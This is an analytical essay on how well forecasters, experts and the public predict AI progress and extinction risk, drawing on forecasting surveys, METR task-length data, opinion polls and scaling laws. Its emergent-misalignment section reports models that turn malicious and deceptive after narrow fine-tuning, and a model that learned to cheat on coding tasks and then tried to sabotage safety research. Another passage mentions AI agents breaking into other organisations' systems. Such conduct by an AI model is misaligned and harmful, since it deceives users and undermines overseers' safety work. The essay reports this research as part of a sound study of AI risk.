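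Forecasting skill may still be useful for long-range questions. The test had only 38 questions, only some of them were about AI, and luck affects everyone's score, which would hide a weak correlation. More questions will be resolved in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

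Experts were less wrong than superforecasters about how capable AI would become, but that doesn't show that the AI specialists among them were right to give higher odds of extinction. The sceptics and worried specialists whom the institute brought together in 2023 already agreed about how capable AI would become, so a better record on capability would not have decided between them.

### Mathematics ahead of schedule

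By 2025 forecasters had seen ChatGPT and could correct for their earlier caution. That year the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and mathematicians had solved only one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports median forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A straight line between the 2030 and 2040 figures passes 50% in about 2037.

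It took about a year. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Alpöge guided the search, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late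 in the argument.

One outcome doesn't show that a 10% forecast was badly calibrated. But this miss was in the same direction as the misses of 2022, and the panel's members had disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Some members came much closer than the median, although nobody had a good way to tell in advance which ones would. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one participant recalls that the question did not feel harder than the others, and adds that only people's accuracy would show how hard it really was.

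Small differences in a question's wording can also affect whether a forecast proves right. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) asks when an AI system operating independently will settle one of the problems and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. Alpöge's proof would not count, because he worked on it with Claude and released it as code, so those forecasters may still be about right.

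A forecast about programming also proved too low within weeks. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the LEAP panel's median forecast for the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the panel's forecast for the end of 2030. The real advance was probably smaller than the scores suggest, though. As a reader pointed out under the article, the section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, but between them they had solved three different ones.

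### The length of task that AI can complete

Many forecasters now use a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR records or estimates how long skilled people take to do each of many tasks, mostly in software, and then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. A model with a 50% task length of five hours succeeds at about half the tasks that take a person five hours. This does not mean the model can work unattended for five hours, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) notes.

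Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked its panel to predict the longest 80% task length that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which meant that more than four fifths of the rise the median expert expected by December had already happened.

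The forecasts will almost certainly prove too low. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time in METR's original plot at four months. At that rate, a time horizon of 3 hours in May would grow to about 12 hours by the end of December.

People who work on the measure have done little better. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the 50% task length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The best model at the time had reached about five hours. By early March a newer one had reached about 12, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. She had started from the trend since 2019, in which task length doubled a little less than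 twice a year, and had added a few hours in case progress had sped up. Doubling every four months would have raised the task length from five hours to 40 over the year. A forecaster who extrapolates a trend has to choose where it begins, and here that choice changed the answer by a factor of two.

The measure also becomes less reliable for long tasks. The 95% interval around that 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had often guessed, rather than timed, how long people would need for them. METR excludes models whose 50% task length exceeds 16 hours when it fits its trend, so Cotra's median forecast lay beyond the range METR uses. A tenfold increase in task length also represents more progress at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks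 and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress has still become harder to measure. The new tasks also suggest where AI has not advanced quickly. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most of the forecasts that proved too low were about work that a computer can check, which is also the easiest work for developers to train models on.

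### Forecasts that came out about right

Forecasters did better in a survey of 413 people who predicted how AI would progress during 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on the AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Three staff at the AI Futures Project, which is known for expecting fast progress, finished 10th, 16th and 41st. They had predicted too much progress on the questions where they did worst compared with other participants.

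These forecasters had an easier task than the 2022 participants. They were predicting one year ahead instead of three, and most made their forecasts after OpenAI announced its o3 model, whose results had already raised expectations. The survey suggests that people can forecast benchmark scores reasonably well over a year in which the trend holds.

The survey doesn't show whose long-range views to trust. The median respondent expected AI to surpass people at every cognitive task by 2030, and those who expected this by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an analysis of the same survey, found that people with earlier dates tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks. But it also explains why someone can hold one of these beliefs without the other. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued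 that human-level AI is decades away. He differs from forecasters who expect it sooner mainly because he thinks benchmarks are weaker evidence of how close it is, so he could predict every score correctly and still expect it later than they do.

### Predicting a single experiment

Forecasting the whole field means predicting the combined result of thousands of projects, and in one study experts did no better than chance at predicting which of two research ideas would work better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two methods for getting round a model's safety training, and asked experts to say which had performed better without seeing the results. For 45 pairs in language research, they recruited 25 researchers, who had written an average of 19 papers each, and had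 five of them vote on each pair. The majority picked the winner for 22 pairs (48.9%), slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

With only 45 pairs, chance could account for some of this. A panel with a true accuracy of 60% would do this badly about one time in twelve. But the votes suggest that the experts had little to go on. On average, an expert agreed with the panel's majority 75% of the time, compared with about 69% if all five had tossed coins. Accuracy rose to 60% when Wen and colleagues counted only the best expert on each topic, but they had chosen those experts by their scores on the same pairs, which inflates the figure.

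The outcomes were partly predictable, however. Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. The model got 64.4% of the 45 pairs right and 77% of a full set of 1,585. Without the extra training, it did no better than guessing. The research literature evidently contains patterns that help predict which idea will win, and the experts either hadn't noticed them or couldn't use them in the nine minutes they spent on each pair, on average.

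Researchers rarely have to choose between two ideas without trying either, so *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well experts choose a series of experiments, using each result to plan the next. The 24 experts worked on eight research problems, such as selecting training data or protecting a model from hostile prompts. They described each experiment to an AI coding agent, which carried it out, with up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the human standard. AI models then did the experts' job under the same conditions. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the human standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

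Opus 5.5 may be better than leading researchers at deciding what to try next, but this doesn't show that it can predict where the field will go. The test problems had clear scores and quick feedback, so a wrong guess wasted only a few hours. It is also unclear whether progress is accelerating. The best models' performance, measured by efficiency, has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But when performance is measured by the quality of the final result, it has doubled about every 15 months throughout. Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into an existing model of AI progress, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. That forecast was not very firm if one new measurement, on eight problems, could move it by a year and a half.

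### The programmers who thought they were faster

Experts have also overestimated AI, even when predicting what it could already do. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on large software projects they knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, machine-learning experts predicted 38%, and the programmers predicted 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the programmers still believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

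METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. METR (2026) estimated in February that AI now cut the time per task by 18% for the ten who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4% for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable because the programmers who gain most from AI had become reluctant to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants had also held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. It thinks the true saving is probably larger than its figures, but doesn't know by how much.

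The experts of 2025 may therefore have been right about the direction of change but expected it too early. If so, they made the opposite mistake to the forecasters in the 2022 tournament, who expected progress to be slower than it was. Assuming that AI will always do more than experts expect would not reliably correct their forecasts, because AI's test scores and its effect on programmers' daily work can change at very different speeds.

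### Emergent misalignment

Training a well-behaved language model a little further on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without telling the user, can make it behave badly in many unrelated situations. It may give malicious advice, deceive people or praise Nazis. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, and his colleagues surveyed people before publishing the result in 2025. They asked them to predict how such an experiment would turn out, without saying that they had already run it. The respondents did not expect the actual result. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans says the survey was small, but that he knows of no theory that had predicted the effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up by other researchers,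 treats the survey as evidence of an alarming gap in the understanding of alignment. Few surprising results in AI research come with a survey like this, taken before people could learn the result and easily convince themselves that they would have predicted it.

The bad behaviour disappeared when Evans's group trained the model on nearly the same examples with the security holes removed, so it was not a fluke of messy data. It also mostly disappeared when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code, for instance for a class on computer security. The original experiment was rather artificial, but researchers at Anthropic later found the same effect in a setup much closer to the company's normal training. They let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, and it went on to try to sabotage safety research. Anthropic has also produced the effect by accident. It trains some models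 to answer every request, however harmful, to find out what they are capable of. Those models turned out to have some malicious tendencies of their own, and staff had been using them in development without knowing it.

Experts made different kinds of mistakes about the Riemann hypothesis and emergent misalignment. The LEAP panel could easily imagine an AI-assisted proof of a famous conjecture but was wrong about when it would come. Evans's respondents were wrong about what training does to a model. These two kinds of error affect the odds of extinction differently.

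Errors about speed do matter. If powerful AI arrives ten years early, any danger from it also arrives early, and people have less time to prepare. Anyone who has estimated the odds of a disaster by a fixed date should then raise them, but the adjustment may be modest. On the LEAP panel's figures, someone who thought slow and rapid progress equally likely, then became certain of rapid progress, would raise their estimate of a global catastrophe by 2100 from 6% to 10%. The estimates of the sceptics and the worried specialists in the institute's 2023 study differed by a factor of more than 150, so even a very large mistake about speed would explain little of that gap.

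Errors about what will happen bear more directly on extinction than errors about when, because extinction depends on what advanced AI systems try to do and whether people can stop them. Two of the main disagreements between those sceptics and specialists were over whether AI systems would develop harmful goals and whether people would notice in time. Anthropic was looking for dangers when it accidentally gave the models it had trained to answer everything a harmful tendency, and it did not notice at first. The case was small, and the models did no reported damage. Forecasters cannot allow for surprises of this kind by moving a date forward, and the next one could be welcome, for instance if good behaviour turned out to spread through a model as readily as bad.

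Forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to catching such errors. They can score people only on questions somebody thought to ask, and the AI questions that came due in 2025 were about benchmarks and similar measures of progress. Evans and his colleagues could ask people to predict emergent misalignment only because they had already discovered it.

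## Can a layperson judge the risk?

Laypeople's estimates of the odds of extinction looked respectable at first, even though AI can surprise the people who study it for a living, as emergent misalignment did. The organisers of the 2022 tournament also put its extinction questions to 912 college graduates, whose median estimates fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped run the tournament, recalls wondering whether his team had learned anything by asking the specialists.

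The organisers then asked members of the same sample again, this time for the X in "a 1-in-X chance" instead of a percentage. Before answering, people read ten examples of events and their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The tournament's full report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), gives both sets of answers.

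| Median estimate for 2100 | Public, in percentages | Public, as "1 in X" with examples | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 0.38% | 3% |

Since 5% is 1 in 20, the first estimate fell by a factor of 750,000. The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, although the new form contained no information about AI.

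The organisers had changed the scale and the examples at the same time, so the result can't show how much each contributed. Both probably matter. Psychologists who asked people about rare everyday hazards found that the choice of scale strongly affected the estimates, even when people could see comparison risks. When Karger's team later removed the rarest examples from the list, several people picked the lowest probability that remained. Karger thinks these people may be bad at judging small probabilities, or may just want to say that the risk is very low. If they mean only that, 2% and 1 in 30 million could express the same opinion, and neither would be much use as a measurement.

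Well-informed people can have the same trouble. Karger recounts that Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, said on a *New York Times* podcast that she was an optimist about AI and put the chance that it causes human extinction at about 15%. Most people would not board a plane with a 15% chance of crashing, so it is hard to tell whether "optimist" or "15%" better expressed her view.

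Examples can also improve an estimate. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of around one in 50,000. Rodriguez could reason that stings probably kill more people than lightning does, but nobody knows whether extinction from AI is more or less likely than a given newborn becoming president. The examples may therefore only have shown the graduates what small probabilities mean.

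When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, nobody had tried the second format on the superforecasters or the experts. It would probably affect them less, because superforecasters are used to working with probabilities and many of the experts had settled views before the tournament. But even if the effect on AI experts were a thousand times smaller than on the public, it would turn their 3% into about 1 in 20,000. They may also have been anchored, since the tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%.

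### Questions with checkable answers

The public did badly on the tournament questions that have since been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its sample of educated laypeople scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, a score that would have ranked about 97th out of 100 in the tournament. Participants had spent months on the questions and could win prizes for good reasoning, so some of the gap is presumably due to preparation. The gap also doesn't show that the public's 2% estimate for extinction from AI is worse than the other groups' estimates, because accuracy on these questions didn't correlate with beliefs about long-range risk even among the participants.

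The public is sometimes less worried than the superforecasters. In the LEAP survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to cause, by the end of 2050, an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The public's median was 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. In 2022, when the question was about extinction, the public's figure was five times the superforecasters'.

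One possible explanation is that people without practice in forecasting don't lower their estimates enough as the event gets worse. The superforecasters rated the limited disaster about 180 times as likely as extinction, while the public rated it only about 18 times as likely. The comparison is rough because different people answered four years apart and the deadlines differed (2050 and 2100). But it suggests that when laypeople estimate the risk of extinction, they may partly be estimating the risk of AI going wrong in some more ordinary way.

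### What the polls of 2026 measured

Most opinion polls avoid these difficulties by not asking for a probability. In September 2026, after AI agents run by several companies broke into other organisations' systems, three pollsters asked Americans about the speed of AI development. Hendrix (2026) sets out their questions and results in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

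| Poll | Dates and sample | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | What US AI companies should do about the speed of research and development | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, keep the current pace 37%, speed up 7% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Whether US companies should stop or slow down developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, keep the current pace 14%, move faster 5% |
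| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology in the US is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |

Quinnipiac found 77% in favour of stopping or slowing down, and CBS found 55% about a week earlier. Sampling error is too small to explain the 22-point gap. Opinion may have moved a little in a week, but the wording probably explains most of the difference. Quinnipiac's question gave people a reason to slow down and made stopping sound temporary, whereas "stop" in the CBS poll could have meant ending AI research for good.

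People who want AI to slow down might fear for their jobs, distrust the companies or expect everyone to die, but they would all give a pollster the same answer. Politics also affects the answers. In the CBS poll, taken shortly after President Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown, 68% of Democrats but only 41% of Republicans wanted companies to stop or slow down. Different estimates of the odds of extinction are unlikely to explain that gap.

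CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. But how much a person worries depends on how much they have to lose and how recently the subject was in the news, as well as how likely they think the harm is. A parent who puts the risk at 1% may worry more than someone who puts it at 20% but has stopped thinking about it because there is nothing they can do. The polls are good evidence of what voters would support, which matters in a democracy whatever the odds are, but no one can infer a probability from them.

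### An hour at Harvard

People's estimates of the risk might become more reliable if they spent time on the arguments. On 11 March 2026, Harvard University hosted an event with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the case for another 35 with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised objections, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of a survey conducted before and after the event.

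Both surveys used the AI Impacts question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, with the added assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because most people didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

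The audience was hardly typical. Its median estimate before the talk was about ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Some of that difference may come from the assumption about unimpeded companies, or from the two and a half years between the surveys. But people who attend a talk based on a book with that title are probably more worried than average already. Those who stayed to fill in the second survey may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although their answers were anonymous.

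Of the 15 audience members who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares see the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and gained clarity. But we would expect the same link if a persuasive speaker had won over people who didn't know the counterarguments. Ten experts are too few to prove much. Without a comparison event where a sceptic gave the main talk, we also can't tell whether the newcomers responded to the strength of the case or to hearing mostly one side of it.

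### Choosing whom to believe

A layperson who can't work out the odds can adopt an expert's estimate, but then has to decide which expert to trust. The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagined a novice faced with two experts who disagree on a subject the novice can't judge directly. The novice can still consider five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

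A layperson can't easily judge the experts' arguments because many of the premises make sense only to specialists, such as claims about what a certain kind of training does to a neural network. Goldman thought a novice could still learn something by watching experts debate, for example if one keeps answering objections and the other has no reply, but he recognised that this might only show who debates better. The 2022 tournament was close to an ideal debate of this kind, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. Some exchanges never reached the evidence. Karger describes an expert who relied on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord and a superforecaster who replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion.

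During the tournament, the AI experts halved their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters lowered theirs from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger is cautious about treating the smaller change as a win for the superforecasters, as a spectator might, partly because the experts may have been reacting to the news. It is also unclear whether the superforecasters moved less because they were right or because they were stubborn.

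Counting heads works only if the heads are independent. Goldman made the point with probabilities. When an expert says that something is true, a listener should update as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(expert says so, if it is true) ÷ P(expert says so, if it is false)

Suppose a researcher is three times as likely to warn of extinction if the danger is serious as if it isn't. One warning then triples the odds that the danger is serious, and warnings from two such researchers who reached their views separately multiply the odds by nine. But if the second researcher would repeat the first one's opinion whether or not it was true, the second warning doesn't change the odds, and neither do any further warnings of that kind.

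A layperson weighing expert agreement about AI needs to know how the experts came to agree. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some had reached that view through their own work, and others had presumably read the same few books and essays or trusted colleagues who had. The sceptics aren't fully independent of one another either, since many start from the same observation that no technology has wiped out humanity so far. The statement didn't include a probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it alongside someone who put it at 90%.

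A layperson can't choose between the two sides by their credentials. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks, and they disagree about whether AI is likely to destroy humanity. The award is good evidence that they understand how to build such networks, but weaker evidence that they can predict how governments, companies and AI systems will behave in an unprecedented situation. Superforecasters can offer their record of past predictions instead. Karger suggests that this record may count for more in ordinary times, but that specialists at the frontier may be better guides if AI is changing the world too quickly for ordinary experience to help. To tell which of these situations we are in, a layperson would first have to settle much of the dispute.

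Even the tournament's organisers had no firm definition of an expert. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided which of them qualified. Some of the most worried specialists may have stayed away because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risks. Three superforecasters told Karger that they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger. Karger also warns against assuming that the truth lies somewhere between the two groups' estimates. Both estimates could be too high, or both too low, so a layperson can't rely on the average.

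The experts have interests that could bias them in either direction. An AI company might play down the danger to avoid regulation, or play it up to make its products sound powerful or to win rules that burden smaller competitors. People who work on AI safety depend on donors who believe that the danger is real, and Soares had a book to promote. Jensen Huang, who objected to Hinton's figure, runs a company that sells the chips used to train AI. These interests don't show that any of them is insincere or mistaken, and because they exist on every side, a layperson can't reach an answer by discounting everyone who has a motive.

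A statement deserves more weight when the speaker gives something up to act on it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. That would be hard to explain as a career move, though he also said he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. His decision is good evidence that he believes the danger is serious, but he could still be wrong.

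Goldman put most hope in track records, because a novice can check some predictions without understanding how the expert made them. Few people can calculate the date of a solar eclipse, but anyone can go outside on the day and look. After enough correct predictions, it is reasonable to trust the astronomer about the next eclipse. Of Goldman's tests, this one helps least with extinction, because nobody would survive to confirm a correct prediction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as a field with "slow accuracy feedback".

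### A mathematician reads up

Some outsiders are better placed than Goldman's novice because they can follow much of the reasoning. One is Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998 and doesn't work on AI safety. In September 2026 he agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of Tsimerman's new Mathematical AI Safety Institute and decided he ought to think harder about extinction. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) describes how far he got.

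He had put off reading about the subject, partly because he feared what he might have to do if the arguments convinced him. If he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he wasn't sure he could face his young grandson without making a big effort to prevent it. A layperson's low estimate can come from this kind of avoidance as easily as from weighing the evidence, and polls can't show which.

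Gowers sorts the debate into layers. The bottom layer contains the arguments people think of when they first consider the subject, the next contains the standard replies, the one after that the replies to those replies, and so on. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which was never released. In it he mainly argued that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now thinks he offered little more than bottom-layer arguments, which would make people who had studied the question roll their eyes.

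People often reply to that argument by citing instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on a system having human feelings. A sceptic can answer that today's models may not have stable enough goals for this to matter, and a worried researcher can point out that companies are training models to pursue longer and longer tasks. Each reply takes more technical knowledge to assess than the one before. An outsider who works through them can learn that some quick dismissals and some quick alarms are mistaken, but may still be unable to turn the remaining arguments into a probability.

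When Gowers eventually read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he finished it within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected. He wasn't a neutral reader, since the book came from another mathematician who had turned to AI safety, and he built much of his post around it. The newcomers at Harvard became more confident in their estimates after hearing the same case for an hour. Gowers, who had thought about it longer, wrote that he was "far too uncertain" to try to persuade anyone of a particular position. He had joined Tsimerman's panel because he didn't know how worried he should be, and with so much at stake he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about it.

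## Why do researchers not know where their research leads?

People inside the AI companies can be just as unsure as Timothy Gowers, an outsider. When Evan Hubinger gave his estimate in September, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI replied that he didn't know his own. People who build machines can usually say what those machines are likely to do, but AI researchers often can't, partly because nobody can keep up with their field.

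### More papers than anyone can read

Researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and several other fields post their papers on arXiv, the world's largest preprint server, often before other scientists have reviewed them. The server received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. On 1 October the server limited each person to two submissions a month, but it still received a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

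Those totals cover every field. For AI alone, lonepatient.top (2026), a personal website, automatically lists each day's new papers in seven categories, including machine learning, language and computer vision. It listed 653 on 10 September. The server announces papers on weekdays, so at that rate the month would have brought about 14,000, roughly a third of all submissions. This estimate is rough because it relies on a single day and the seven categories include some work that has little to do with AI. It is at least plausible, since the server's own *Article statistics for 2025* show 12,840 computer science papers for September 2025, before much of the recent growth.

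If a reader took an hour over each paper, which is quick for technical work, a month's AI papers would take about 14,000 hours. At 160 hours a month, that is a little over seven years of work. Skimming each paper for ten minutes would still take more than 14 months. *Authors and titles for July 2026* lists 4,580 entries in the server's own artificial intelligence category, and reading only those, at an hour each, would take well over two years.

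Researchers don't need to read every paper. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the new limit, notes that submissions to the AI category grew more than sixfold in two years while other categories doubled. Knowledge of AI has surely not grown sixfold. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the server's editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small share of authors for large numbers of poor papers. Knowing which papers to skip is harder. Experts who had to pick the better of two research ideas did no better than chance, so they may not be much better at spotting the paper that will matter in three years.

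Literature reviews help, but they go out of date quickly. For *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) gathered 1,250 papers on AI systems that help improve themselves. Their main search found fewer than ten papers a quarter in early 2024 and about 500 in the second quarter of 2026. They sorted the papers mostly with automatic rules, and estimate that about one in seven of those added in a second search is barely relevant.

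### What companies keep to themselves

Even someone who read every published paper would miss a lot, because outsiders can see research inside the leading AI companies only through what the companies publish. Chen and colleagues point out that this hides the most advanced work in particular.

Companies may become more secretive. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former staff of leading AI companies, and nine were academics. The interviewers asked whether a company would release a model that could do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected the company to keep the model to itself and a fifth expected a public release.

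Participants who expected secrecy most often said that a release would help competitors. Another reason was that computing power is scarce. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing used for research inside the company might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries, so renting the same chips to customers would be wasteful. Those who expected a release answered that the companies need revenue and have to keep raising billions from investors. A company could also sell a weaker model and keep the best one for itself.

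Secrecy partly explains why a professor can't tell where AI research is heading, but it doesn't explain Wolfe's uncertainty. He and Hubinger can presumably both see models that the public can't, yet Hubinger gave a figure above 10% and Wolfe couldn't give one.

### What training fixes and what it leaves open

The people who train a model choose its design, its data and the rule for scoring its output. Training then adjusts the model's numbers until the scores are good. This process largely determines how well the model does, on average, on examples like the ones it trained on. But many different settings of the numbers can produce the same score, so a good score doesn't determine how the model gets its results or what it will do with inputs unlike those examples.

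As a simple example, suppose the training data consist of three points, and the right answers are 0 at x = 0, 1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2. The formula y = x fits them. So does y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2), because the added part is zero at all three points. At x = 3 the first formula gives 3 and the second gives 9, and at x = 10 they give 10 and 730. Nobody could find out which formula the training had produced by testing it only at the three original points.

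Researchers face the same difficulty with a model's motives. One model might give true answers because training has made it aim at the truth, while another gives whatever answer its grader will approve. As long as the grader recognises true answers, both models give the same answers and earn the same score. Their answers differ only when the grader is wrong or absent, and a much more capable model would often work on problems that no human grader could check.

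### The forecast that works

Researchers can predict one result of training very well. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes at DeepMind and fitted a formula to their errors. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
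| L | The loss, or average error. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next | The quantity to predict |
| N | How many adjustable numbers the model has | Chosen by the developer |
| D | How many tokens the model trains on | Chosen by the developer |
| E | The error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable | 1.69 |
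| A and a | How large the penalty for a limited model is, and how fast it shrinks as N grows | 406.4 and 0.34 |
| B and b | How large the penalty for limited data is, and how fast it shrinks as D grows | 410.7 and 0.28 |

A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text should have a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. If the developer makes both ten times larger, which takes about 100 times as much computing, the loss should fall to 1.81. The probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token would then rise from about 14% to 16%. The constants differ for other data and model designs, but a company can fit the formula to small models and get a good estimate of a large model's loss before training it.

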